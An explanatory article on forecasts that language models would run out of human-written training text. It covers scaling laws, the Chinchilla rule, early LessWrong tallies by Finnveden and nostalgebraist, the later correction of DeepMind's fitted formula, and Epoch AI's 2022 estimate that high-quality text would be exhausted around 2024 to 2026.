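# Warnings that AI would run out of human text to learn from: who raised them, how they reasoned and how they fared

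## Why language models need so much human text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text that people wrote. In the early 2020s forecasters and bloggers began to warn that developers would eventually run out of it, and academics and heads of AI companies took up the warning. They argued that better models need more text, and that developers' demand for text grows faster than people write it. Until 2022 most researchers had little reason to worry about either point.

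### What happens in pretraining

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, which repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The training program compares these probabilities with the text that actually comes next, then adjusts the model slightly so that the correct continuation would have received a higher probability. It does this by changing the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Nobody has to label the text beforehand, because the text itself contains the answer to each exercise, so developers can use almost any writing.

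The "next bit" is a token, the unit of text a model reads, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024), a paper from the research group Epoch AI, puts a token at about 0.8 of an English word. A trillion tokens is therefore about 800 billion words, though the ratio varies a little with how the text is split.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.3 if it was one tenth. Researchers average this over a large body of text. Some report perplexity, which is the same measure on another scale. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were picking among ten equally likely tokens. Loss is only an indirect measure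 of ability. *Thoughts on Chinchilla* (2023), a blog post, describes a case at Google where two models were trained with the same amount of compute, and the larger one had the worse loss but did better on practical tests.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, gave the approximation that nearly everyone now uses. Each parameter costs two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more when the training program works out the adjustment. That makes six:

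C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only the parameters in use. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a later stage of training, the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers.

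### Where the text comes from

Most training text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages, is the raw material for most open training datasets. Developers strip out the menus and computer code around each page, remove duplicates and discard much of the rest as too poor to learn from. They then mix in books, news, program code, encyclopedias and scientific papers.

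*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists the sources of the text used to train Chinchilla, a model from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Web pages that DeepMind had collected itself made up 45% of the text, books 30%, news 10%, a cleaned-up part of Common Crawl 10%, code 4% and Wikipedia 1%. Wikipedia is so small that the training run made 3.4 passes (full readings) through it. The run used only about a fifth of the news collection and about an eighth of the code, so DeepMind had text left over.

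### Why text seemed plentiful

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, noted that hundreds of billions of words were already online, while their colleagues still tested programs on collections of a million words or fewer. The two worked at Microsoft and wanted a better grammar checker. They trained four standard learning methods to choose between words that people mix up, such as "then" and "than", and increased the amount of text from a million words to a billion. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase and was still rising at a billion. They suggested that the field should perhaps spend less on algorithms and more on collecting text. As in pretraining, any well-edited text already contained the right answers for their task.

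Google took the idea further. Franz and Brants (2006) wrote that "there's no data like more data" in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, which announced the release of word-sequence counts from a trillion words of public web pages. Three years later, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira made that collection their main example in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. It was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, but it was a million times larger than the Brown Corpus, the standard collection of their student days, and they argued that its size outweighed its flaws. In speech recognition and machine translation, simple methods with a lot of text kept beating clever methods with less. They described text annotated by experts as scarce, because it is slow and expensive to make. Plain text was plentiful on the web, which they put at a trillion pages, and they urged readers to go out and gather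 data.

In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the blogger Gwern Branwen presented GPT-3 as the latest case of what Banko and Brill had seen, and remarked that its training data would fit on a laptop. OpenAI's training run made only about half a pass through that data.

### Two recipes for spending compute

Whether text is plentiful depends on how much of it a model can use, and estimates of that amount changed between 2020 and 2022. The change came from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict loss from model size, amount of data or training compute. Researchers train many small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to larger models that nobody has trained yet.

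A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to trade model size against training data. Since C ≈ 6ND, doubling the size of the model halves the amount of text it can be trained on. A model that is too small lacks the capacity to learn all it could from the text, while one that is too large is trained on too little of it. Compute-optimal training means choosing the model size and amount of data that give the lowest loss for that compute.

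Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most new compute should go into larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five times larger and use only about twice the text. They estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of text as compute to the power 0.27. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote. Their experiments used a single dataset of 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion parameters) and Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG (530 billion) each trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens, even though MT-NLG was about three times the size of GPT-3.

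Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the exercise with over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of compute between model size and text in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths and found which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they set nine compute budgets and found the model size with the lowest loss for each. Third, they fitted one formula for loss to all the results. The exponents were 0.46 to 0.50 for model size and 0.50 to 0.54 for text. When model size doubles, the amount of text should therefore double too.

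Their estimates come to about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with one billion parameters should be trained on 20 billion tokens, and one with a trillion parameters on 21 trillion. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. The estimates imply it should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times the number used.

To test whether a smaller model trained on more text would do better, DeepMind gave Chinchilla the same compute as Gopher but made it a quarter of the size, with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. This is strong evidence that Gopher was too big for the amount of text it was trained on, though it comes from only one pair of large models, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged.

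The earlier paper reached such a different result partly because of a technical setting. During training, the program makes smaller and smaller adjustments, on a schedule that should end when the text does. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models and measured losses partway through. A run measured mid-schedule looks worse than a run of the same length that was planned to stop there. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this error helped tilt the result towards model size. Many of the earlier models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly as models grow.

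### The square-root rule

The two ingredients of the newer recipe, C ≈ 6ND and D ≈ 20N, are enough to work out how much text a given amount of compute calls for. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens give 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. To go the other way, replace N with D/20 in the first formula. Then C ≈ (6/20) × D², and so

D ≈ √(20/6 × C)

The best amount of training text grows with the square root of compute. With a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the best model would be ten times larger and trained on ten times as much text, or 14 trillion tokens. Under the 2020 recipe, the same increase in compute would have required only three and a half times as much text.

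| Growth in compute | Growth in text, Kaplan and colleagues | Growth in text, Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 3.5 times | 10 times |
| 10,000 times | 12 times | 100 times |

The gap widens with every step, so the 2022 result turned a remote worry into a near one. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that their projections called for far more text than anyone was then using, and that collecting datasets deserved as much attention as engineering. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens are about 1.1 trillion words. A single model could now use roughly as much text as the whole collection from which Google had published its counts in 2006 to show how abundant text was.

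The figure of 20 is less certain than the finding that model size and the amount of text should grow together. *Thoughts on Chinchilla* explains that the growth rates held up on several datasets, but the ratio can change with the text and the model's design; a cleaner dataset might need fewer tokens for the same result. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, also disputed the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported. All the original experiments used less than one full pass over the data, so the rule applies to fresh text, and how far repeated text can replace it was left to later experiments.

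Developers also have a reason to go well past 20 tokens per parameter. The rule minimises loss for a fixed training budget, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, and it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, which rises with the number of parameters. Companies with many users therefore train a smaller model on more data than is compute-optimal, a practice called overtraining. *Thoughts on Chinchilla* gives an example based on one of the fitted formulas, which favours rather more text per parameter than the rule of thumb. By that formula, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 339 billion tokens reaches the same loss as one with 2.8 billion parameters trained on 156 billion. The smaller model takes 16% more compute to train and more than twice the text, but for a popular product the savings from running it outweigh the extra training cost. The square-root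 rule therefore underestimates how much text such a company will want.

### What "running out" can mean

Training a model on a book doesn't use the book up the way burning oil does, so the next model can train on it again. In all the forecasts, "running out" therefore has to mean something other than text being consumed, and the phrase has had three different meanings.

Running out can mean that one training run uses the whole data stock, the estimated total amount of existing text that developers could use for training. Villalobos and colleagues forecast when this would happen by comparing dataset sizes with the effective stock, which excludes low-quality text and counts useful repetition. Once a run reaches that size, all the text still exists, but the next, larger run cannot have a larger dataset of the same kind.

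Running out can also mean that demand for text grows faster than the supply. In the 2024 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that training datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, while the stock of text on the web was growing by between 0% and 10% a year. At those rates, demand rises tenfold in a little over two and a half years, while supply rises by less than a third. If the stock is large to begin with, this kind of shortage can exist for years before any developer notices it.

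Running out of text can also mean that progress slows for lack of it. People in the industry call the point where they expect this the data wall. The 2020 scaling laws give a rough idea of the size of the effect. When text is ample and the developer uses compute efficiently, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. When the dataset is the bottleneck and grows only at the slow rate that Kaplan and colleagues recommended, the same increase lowers the loss by about 7%. If the dataset stops growing, larger models eventually stop improving and start to memorise. The slowdown could come before a single training run uses the whole stock of text, if the remaining text is poor or its owners withhold it, and it might never come if developers find something else for their models to learn from.

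## Two forum posts that counted the world's text, 2020 and 2022

Two early attempts to compare the demand for training text with the world's supply appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Many of its regular readers think advanced AI could be catastrophic and put a lot of effort into estimating when it will arrive. A typical post is a long, informal calculation with stated uncertainties, and the comments take the place of peer review. Lukas Finnveden published the first attempt in 2020. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published the second in July 2022, a few months after the Chinchilla paper.

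The two authors belonged to the same small community. In his post, Finnveden links to nostalgebraist's explanation of scaling laws and thanks Joseph Carlsmith and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both wrote about the arrival and dangers of advanced AI. Other LessWrong users later cited the post in their own timelines, their term for estimates of when AI will reach a given capability. One reviewer praised Finnveden for extending curves that everyone else had only looked at.

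### A forecast that needed a text count

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Finnveden wanted to learn when AI would become transformative, which in this community means changing society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He plotted the test scores OpenAI had published for eight versions of GPT-3, from small to large, against each version's loss. Then he used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to work out how much compute it would take to reach a given loss, and so a given score.

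Finnveden used a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, to get from test scores to a date. Cotra's central model estimates how many parameters a network needs to match a person at some task, and then how many training examples a network of that size needs. The computation each example takes depends on its "horizon", the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the network helped. The horizon for predicting a token is about a quarter of a second of human reading. It might be 100,000 times longer for a task where it takes days to see whether a strategy works. Cotra's median for the number of parameters fell close to the point where Finnveden's curves neared the best possible scores, which he counted as some evidence for that median. The 80% interval around it ran from roughly the size of GPT-3 to a model millions of times larger.

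Text entered the calculation because two formulas in the 2020 scaling laws contradict each other when extended far enough. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted one that predicts loss from compute, assuming unlimited text, and another that predicts loss from model size and the amount of text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND operations, even if it reads each token only once. Beyond about a trillion parameters, this minimum exceeds the compute that the first formula allows. Finnveden assumed that the second formula would hold. Under it, the amount of text grows as model size to the power 0.74, so a model 100 times larger needs about 30 times as much text. For the same increase in size, the recipe that developers were then following would have required five or six times as much text, and the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind published more than a year later, required 100 times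 as much. Since Finnveden already expected the need for text to grow fairly steeply, it made sense to mark on his chart where text might run short.

### Finnveden's tally

He started with the GPT-3 paper's figure for Common Crawl, a little under a trillion words, or slightly more than a trillion tokens. Then he listed the sources a developer could turn to next.

He first considered getting more text from the web. Judging by Wikipedia, adding other languages would only about double the amount. But Google reported well over 100 petabytes in its search index, while Common Crawl advertised only "petabytes". If a similar share of Google's data was usable, it might hold 10 to 100 times as many words, though he expected the extra pages to be worse on average. Google Books had scanned more than 40 million titles, which at 90,000 words each came to about 4 trillion words of good prose. He estimated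 that transcribing all the speech on YouTube would yield around a trillion words, too few to matter much. Training on the video itself could add vastly more data, though with less information in each byte. Finally, some companies held private data that they could train on if they wanted to, such as Google's Gmail, Google Docs and speech from its video meetings.

Finnveden found no "knock-down argument that data won't be a bottleneck". He still thought developers could get at least ten times as much data as Common Crawl if there was enough money in it. Even after that, he would have been surprised if useful data ran out completely, but not shocked if less efficient sources made training up to ten times more expensive.

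He therefore treated a text shortage as an added cost, and a modest one compared with the rest of his forecast. He thought near-perfect scores would more likely than not require 100,000 to a million times more training compute than GPT-3, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. He then lowered that cost by about a factor of ten to account for both better software and obstacles such as data, because he expected progress in software to outweigh the obstacles.

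A researcher in language processing objected in the comments that ever larger collections might have to draw on low-quality text, and that progress could then stall long before the text ran out. The researcher suggested that going heavily multilingual, or adding images, might help. Finnveden had allowed for worse text in his tally, but only as a rough penalty on cost.

### How the tally compares with later estimates

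Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI later estimated the amount of text in most of the same sources, in the 2022 and 2024 versions of their paper. Some of Finnveden's entries were far off.

| Source | Finnveden, 2020 | Later estimate by Villalobos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | just under 1 trillion words | 45 to 280 trillion words, unfiltered |
| Google's index compared with Common Crawl | 10 to 100 times larger | about 4 times larger |
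| Digitised books | 4 trillion words (Google Books only) | 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words |
| Speech on YouTube | 1 trillion words in total | 0.13 to 1.3 trillion words uploaded each year |
| Email | 30 billion messages a year | about 100 trillion messages a year |

The Common Crawl entry matters most because he measured everything else against it. His figure was roughly 50 to 300 times too small, though the comparison is not quite fair because the later estimate covers raw page text, most of which developers discard. The two errors about the web partly cancel. He guessed that Google held between 10 and 100 trillion words, and in 2022 the Epoch AI group's central estimate for all indexed websites was 220 trillion, so his upper figure was about half that.

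The figure of thirty billion emails a year cannot be right, because it would be only about four for each person on Earth. Villalobos and colleagues cite a count of more than 300 billion a day. Most of these are newsletters and advertisements, but if only a tenth are unique and those average 50 words, a year's email still contains about 625 trillion tokens.

His estimate for books was higher because he counted what Google had scanned. The later estimate starts from e-books on sale and the Internet Archive's library, which is closer to what a developer other than Google could hope to get.

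Most of the mistakes made the supply look smaller than it was, so his cautious conclusion was more reliable than his arithmetic. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, more than ten times the Common Crawl figure he started from. He was right about the tenfold growth, and developers achieved it without Gmail, largely by using the kind of web text he had undercounted.

Finnveden (2023) later collected the post and two follow-ups, which checked his curves against newer models, in a series also called *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. The first follow-up, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), appeared in April 2022, just after the Chinchilla paper, and its comments show how LessWrong readers first reacted to that paper. One reader laid DeepMind's new curves over the old ones and estimated by eye that 10²⁵ FLOP would now achieve what had seemed to need 10²⁷.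 To someone estimating timelines, a hundredfold saving in compute brought powerful AI closer. The saving also required more training text, but no widely read post dwelt on this until July.

### What nostalgebraist took from Chinchilla

The July post has the title *chinchilla's wild implications*. Nostalgebraist built it on the third of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues had used, a single formula fitted to the losses of all their models:

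loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term, 1.69, is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can foresee exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and it shrinks as the model grows. The third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. Because these are separate terms, anyone can put in a published model's figures and see whether its size or its training data added more to its loss.

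For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the penalty for size is 0.052 and the penalty for text is 0.251. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they are 0.083 and 0.163. DeepMind raised the size penalty by 0.031 when it cut the model to a quarter of the size, and lowered the text penalty by 0.088 when it added text.

Gopher's text penalty alone, 0.251, is larger than Chinchilla's two penalties combined. If the formula is right, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have done slightly worse than Chinchilla.

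The marginal gains also favor text. Making a model 1% larger cuts its size penalty by about 0.34%, and training it on 1% more text cuts its text penalty by about 0.28%. Both changes take the same extra compute. For Gopher, the extra text would have helped about four times as much as the extra parameters. Nostalgebraist concluded that text, rather than model size, was now the constraint on language models, and that the largest recent ones were wastefully big.

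PaLM, which Google had announced in April 2022, used the most training compute of these. It had 540 billion parameters and had trained on 780 billion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to the formula, the best model for that much compute would have only 63 billion parameters, fewer than Chinchilla, and would train on 6.7 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.88, compared with 1.92 for PaLM. That is about three quarters of the improvement that the same formula gives for Chinchilla over Gopher. Google already had the computers for such a run, but nostalgebraist wanted to know whether anyone had 6.7 trillion tokens.

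### Adding up the disclosed corpora

Nostalgebraist added up the sizes of all the text collections disclosed in papers on large language models. The total was 3.2 trillion tokens, less than half of what was needed to make the best use of PaLM's compute. Even that total overstated the amount of distinct text, because different laboratories' web collections overlap.

DeepMind's own collection accounts for most of a total that size. Hoffmann and colleagues report how many passes Chinchilla's training made over each source, and dividing the tokens taken from a source by its number of passes gives the source's full size. The collection had about 670 billion tokens of news, 560 billion of books, 510 billion of web pages that DeepMind gathered itself, 430 billion of code, 180 billion from the cleaned-up part of Common Crawl and 4 billion from Wikipedia, or about 2.35 trillion in all. The training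 run used a good part of it.

There were signs that some of the better collections had already run short. The PaLM paper reports that subsets of its data were beginning to repeat, which nostalgebraist found notable because Google presumably had as much text as anyone. DeepMind likewise went through its main web collection 1.24 times when training Chinchilla. A developer can always use more of the leftover news and code, but that changes the proportions of the mixture, which Hoffmann and colleagues had chosen deliberately for Chinchilla.

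Nostalgebraist complained that nobody outside the laboratories could tell whether text had run out. Papers gave pages to a model's design but only a few lines to its data. They seldom explained how many web pages a laboratory had collected, how many its filters had removed or whether a longer crawl would have found more. Since the formula made text the more valuable ingredient, nostalgebraist thought the papers were leaving out the part that mattered.

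The complaint was fair, and it also shows the weakness of adding up disclosed corpora. A disclosed corpus shows what one team had gathered and chosen to keep by a certain date. Until 2022 most teams were following a recipe that called for about 300 billion tokens, so they had no reason to gather ten times that. The total is therefore a minimum for the supply of text and a poor guide to the maximum.

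Later counts suggest that the minimum was low. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that scientific papers contain 0.6 to 1 trillion words, digitised books 0.6 to 1.8 trillion and public code 0.3 to 4.2 trillion. (The code figure is rough because they counted a terabyte as 200 billion "words".) Together these come to between 1.5 and 7 trillion words, excluding web pages, whereas nostalgebraist's 3.2 trillion tokens are about 2.6 trillion words with the web included. The Educating Silicon blog post *How much LLM training data is there, in the limit?* (2024) put the usable public text at 40 to 90 trillion tokens in English and 100 to 200 trillion with other languages included. On the estimate for all languages, the sum of disclosed corpora was at most about a thirtieth of what developers might eventually collect.

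Nostalgebraist also singled out code as a field where the amount of existing text was tiny compared with the gains that more of it would bring. This claim is harder to judge because Epoch AI's range for the amount of public code spans more than a factor of ten. If the upper end is right, there was ten times as much as DeepMind had collected.

### Private text

Several readers commented that the count should extend beyond the public web, because Google, Meta and others held huge amounts of private writing. Privacy law restricted training on it, at least in some countries, but a few commenters pointed out that a state with access to its citizens' messages might not face the same limits. If so, a shortage of text would affect private companies in democracies first.

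Educating Silicon estimated that Facebook posts alone contain about 140 trillion tokens, more than forty times nostalgebraist's total, and that all stored email contains about 1,200 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that Meta's messaging apps carry about 165 trillion tokens a year.

The value of this text is less clear. The average WhatsApp message in their sample was under six words long, and they noted that the quality of such data for training is poorly documented. A model trained on private messages may also repeat them to strangers, a risk that Hoffmann and colleagues had raised even for data from the web. Still, unlike the sum of disclosed corpora, Finnveden's tally and these comments both indicate that the nearest limits on text in 2022 were legal and commercial, and that a company or a government could decide to change them.

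### The error in the formula

The demand side of nostalgebraist's comparison had a flaw of its own, and it took almost two years to surface. In April 2024 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Josh You, all then at Epoch AI, published *Chinchilla Scaling*, their attempt to repeat the fit. DeepMind had not released the underlying numbers. The four therefore took a chart from the paper, in which each training run appears as a coloured dot, read the position of each dot from the image file and converted its colour back into a loss. This gave them 245 of the 400 or more runs. They set aside five outliers, which had very little text for their size, and fitted the same formula to the rest:

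loss = 1.82 + 482.0 / N^0.348 + 2085.4 / D^0.366

They found two causes for the difference. First, DeepMind's paper had rounded the exponent on text from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because D is a very large number, this small change inflates the text penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Second, the fitting program averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. DeepMind's authors confirmed this fault. It also explains why their confidence intervals were too narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs.

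The faulty fit, from DeepMind's third method, implies that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale. The other two methods implied about 20, which is also the ratio used to train Chinchilla. This mismatch was a sign of the error. Nostalgebraist had noticed that the third method disagreed with the others and warned readers not to rely on the exact figures. The corrected fit also gives about 20, so all three methods now agree.

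Epoch AI's summary of *Chinchilla Scaling* lists nostalgebraist's "popular blog post" among the works that relied on the faulty constants, along with several of Epoch AI's own. The summary doesn't assess how much of the post's argument still holds, but applying both versions of the formula to the same models gives some idea.

| Model and constants | Penalty for size | Penalty for text | Value of 1% more text compared with 1% more parameters |
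|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, DeepMind's fit | 0.052 | 0.251 | 4.0 times |
| Gopher, corrected fit | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.8 times |
| Chinchilla, DeepMind's fit | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.6 times |
| Chinchilla, corrected fit | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.0 times |

With the new constants, the penalties for size hardly change, while those for text fall by about half. Gopher is still badly short of text, so nostalgebraist was right about the generation of models that the post criticised. But Chinchilla is now almost exactly balanced between the two. With the old constants, even Chinchilla seemed short of text, as if DeepMind had not gone far enough.

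Under the corrected formula, a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters could match Chinchilla with only Gopher's 300 billion tokens, so the claim about infinitely large models is wrong. Training it would take nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute, but a developer with spare computers and no more text could still do it. A fixed supply of text therefore slows progress before stopping it.

The post's central comparison changes most. With DeepMind's rounded constants, a compute-optimal model trained with PaLM's compute would need 6.7 trillion tokens. Restoring the missing digits alone lowers this to 5.3 trillion, and the corrected fit lowers it to about 2.7 trillion, for a model of some 150 billion parameters. That is less than the 3.2 trillion tokens nostalgebraist had found in the disclosed corpora. If Google could have obtained them all, it could have trained such a model in 2022 without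 repeating any text. PaLM's estimated loss from having too little text also falls, from 0.042 to 0.012.

With the old constants, 3.2 trillion tokens would be the best amount for a run about 10% larger than Chinchilla's. The new constants raise that limit by only a factor of five in compute, to a run about 40% larger than PaLM's, so a developer planning the next model after PaLM would still have reached it. The corrected fit is also very imprecise. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, *Chinchilla Scaling* allows for 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. Since the amount of text grows with the square root of that ratio, the demand for text is uncertain by a factor of about three.

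The correction removes the post's most alarming number but not its general point, that the supply laboratories had disclosed was about to become too small. The more serious problem was with the supply figure, because nostalgebraist had counted the text that laboratories had collected and readers took it for all the text that existed. They therefore underestimated the supply by a factor of thirty or more, whereas the error in the demand was a factor of two or three.

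### From a forum post to a citation

Villalobos and colleagues, who were professional forecasters, cited the post in October 2022 as earlier work on the same question. They reported its estimate that there was too little good text to scale a compute-optimal model beyond 1.6 times Chinchilla's size. That figure is close to the ratio of DeepMind's full text collection to the 1.4 trillion tokens it used to train Chinchilla. The larger total of 3.2 trillion tokens would allow a model 2.3 times Chinchilla's size, at 20 tokens per parameter.

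The citation described the post as an estimate of the stock of text, but its writer had complained that nobody could tell how much text there was. Villalobos and colleagues wanted to improve on the earlier work by estimating the supply directly, source by source. They also wanted to model how supply and demand would grow, because neither Finnveden nor nostalgebraist had given a year in which the text would run out.

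## Epoch AI's 2022 forecast that good text would run out by 2026

Epoch AI was a few months old when Villalobos and colleagues began estimating when the shortage would come. Its seven founders wanted to forecast when and how transformative AI would arrive, and six of them wrote the paper. In *Announcing Epoch*, they list backgrounds in machine learning, statistics, economics, physics and forecasting. Tamay Besiroglu, for example, had led strategy at Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, and worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied threats to human survival.

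The group had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement see advanced AI as a grave danger. The founders introduced Epoch AI on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2022, and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation from the same movement, was its fiscal sponsor. Epoch AI also worked with Open Philanthropy, where Cotra had written the report that Finnveden used, and one of Epoch AI's first publications explained Cotra's model. The group later worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well, according to Epoch AI's *Our funding*.

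Epoch AI's founders had already charted the training compute of more than 100 models and the size of more than 200 training datasets, so measuring the supply of text extended their earlier work. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) begin *Will we run out of ML data?*, their short summary of the paper, with nostalgebraist's argument that text would soon hold language models back. They wanted to know what year the largest training dataset would be as big as the whole data stock.

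### Projecting the demand

The simplest projection extends the past growth of training datasets. Villalobos and colleagues found that the datasets used to train language models had doubled every 15.8 months, with a 90% interval of 11 to 21 months, or grown about 69% a year. The largest dataset in October 2022 had 2 trillion words. They counted only unique words, so training on the same text twice did not add to the total. *Will We Have Enough Data?*, an article in the newsletter of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, traces the growth back further, from about 100,000 words in the largest datasets in 1992 to a trillion in 2022.

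Past growth might be a bad guide, because it depended on an unusually fast rise in training compute over the previous decade. The group therefore made a second projection from its forecasts of how much compute developers could afford. It used the Chinchilla rule to turn each year's compute into a dataset size, so a slowdown in chip spending would also slow the projected growth in demand for text. The compute forecasts covered a very wide range, and in some scenarios spending rose to 1% of GDP.

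The two projections give almost the same dataset sizes for the first few years and then diverge, so the choice between them hardly affects a forecast for 2024 but shifts a forecast for the 2030s by most of a decade.

### Estimating the supply

To estimate how much text existed, Villalobos and colleagues built five separate models and combined them.

| What the model counts | Central estimate, trillions of words | 90% interval |
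|---|---|---|
| Text in Common Crawl | 96 | 45 to 280 |
| Websites in search indexes | 220 | 52 to 6,500 |
| Popular platforms, scaled up to the whole internet | 440 | 120 to 1,500 |
| Everything internet users have written | 2,000 | 650 to 6,300 |
| All digitally recorded speech and writing | 146,000 | 34,000 to 428,000 |
| The five combined | 740 | 69 to 71,000 |

Each model multiplies a few rough guesses. For internet users, the group assumed that each person online writes between 10,000 and 100,000 words a year, multiplied that by the number of users and added up the yearly totals. For recorded speech, it assumed that everyone speaks or writes 5,000 to 20,000 words a day and that some device records between 0.5% and 50% of them. For platforms, it added up estimates for YouTube, Twitter and blogs and assumed that these make up between 5% and 40% of the internet.

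The combined interval spans a factor of a thousand, mostly because of the two largest models, which the group trusted least. The group explained the range by who could obtain the text. A single rich company such as Google could very likely obtain about 100 trillion words, and all the technology companies together about 1,000 trillion. Reaching 10,000 trillion would require humanity to record its phone calls, text messages and video meetings for years.

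The stock of text also grows, and the group modelled new text as the product of world population, the share of people online and a constant amount of writing per person. This model fitted the number of Reddit submissions better than a plain exponential or S-curve did. It projected that the stock would grow by about 7% a year, slowing to 1% by 2100 as fewer people remained offline. Demand was growing about ten times as fast, so it would eventually catch up with the stock unless something changed.

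### What counted as good text

Developers were selective about the text they trained on. Most writing online comes from ordinary users, and models had done better with books and scientific papers. Villalobos and colleagues therefore also estimated the much smaller stock of "high-quality" text, and their famous forecast concerns only that stock.

Epoch AI had no direct measure of quality, so it looked at what experienced developers used. It counted text as high quality if the text had already passed some test of usefulness. For example, scientists review each other's papers, editors keep correcting Wikipedia, and Reddit users vote for the links they like. To see how much of each kind developers wanted, Epoch examined three collections: The Pile, a public mixture from 2020; MassiveText, which DeepMind used to train Chinchilla; and the text used to train PaLM. About half of a typical collection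 came from the web and social media. Books made up 15% to 20%, scientific papers 10% to 20%, and code and news less than 10% each.

They then worked backwards from their estimates that digitised books, papers and public code contained between 1.5 and 7 trillion words and made up 30% to 50% of a good dataset. If these sources contain 3.6 trillion words and make up 40% of the dataset, for instance, the whole dataset has 9 trillion. That was the central estimate for all the good text in the world, with a 90% interval of 4.6 to 17 trillion. The group assumed that the stock of good text would grow by 4% to 5% a year, in line with the world economy, because professionals write much of it.

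The estimate's weak point is that Epoch never counted how much good text the web contained. It inferred the amount by assuming that developers would add web text only in proportion to their books and papers. In the example above, that allows 5.4 trillion words from outside books, papers and code, about 6% of what the same paper attributed to Common Crawl. If developers could change the proportions without harming their models, the estimate of 9 trillion would no longer limit them.

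### The dates and the doubts

Each curve for demand meets each curve for supply at a date. The table gives the median year and the 90% interval.

| Stock | If datasets keep growing as before | If datasets follow expected compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | mid-2024 (2023 to 2025) | early 2024 (2023 to 2025) |
| Low-quality text | 2032 (2028 to 2039) | 2040 (2034 to 2048) |
| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062) | 2038 (2032 to 2049) |

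Low-quality text here means the full stock of 740 trillion words. The group was less sure about images and described its figures for them as lower bounds.

The paper's descriptions of the forecast were less precise than its published medians. The abstract says good text will run out "likely before 2026", while the list of main findings gives a range of 2023 to 2027. A rough calculation supports the later dates. A dataset of 2 trillion words growing by 69% a year would catch up with a stock of 9 trillion growing by 4.5% a year at about the end of 2025, more than a year after the medians.

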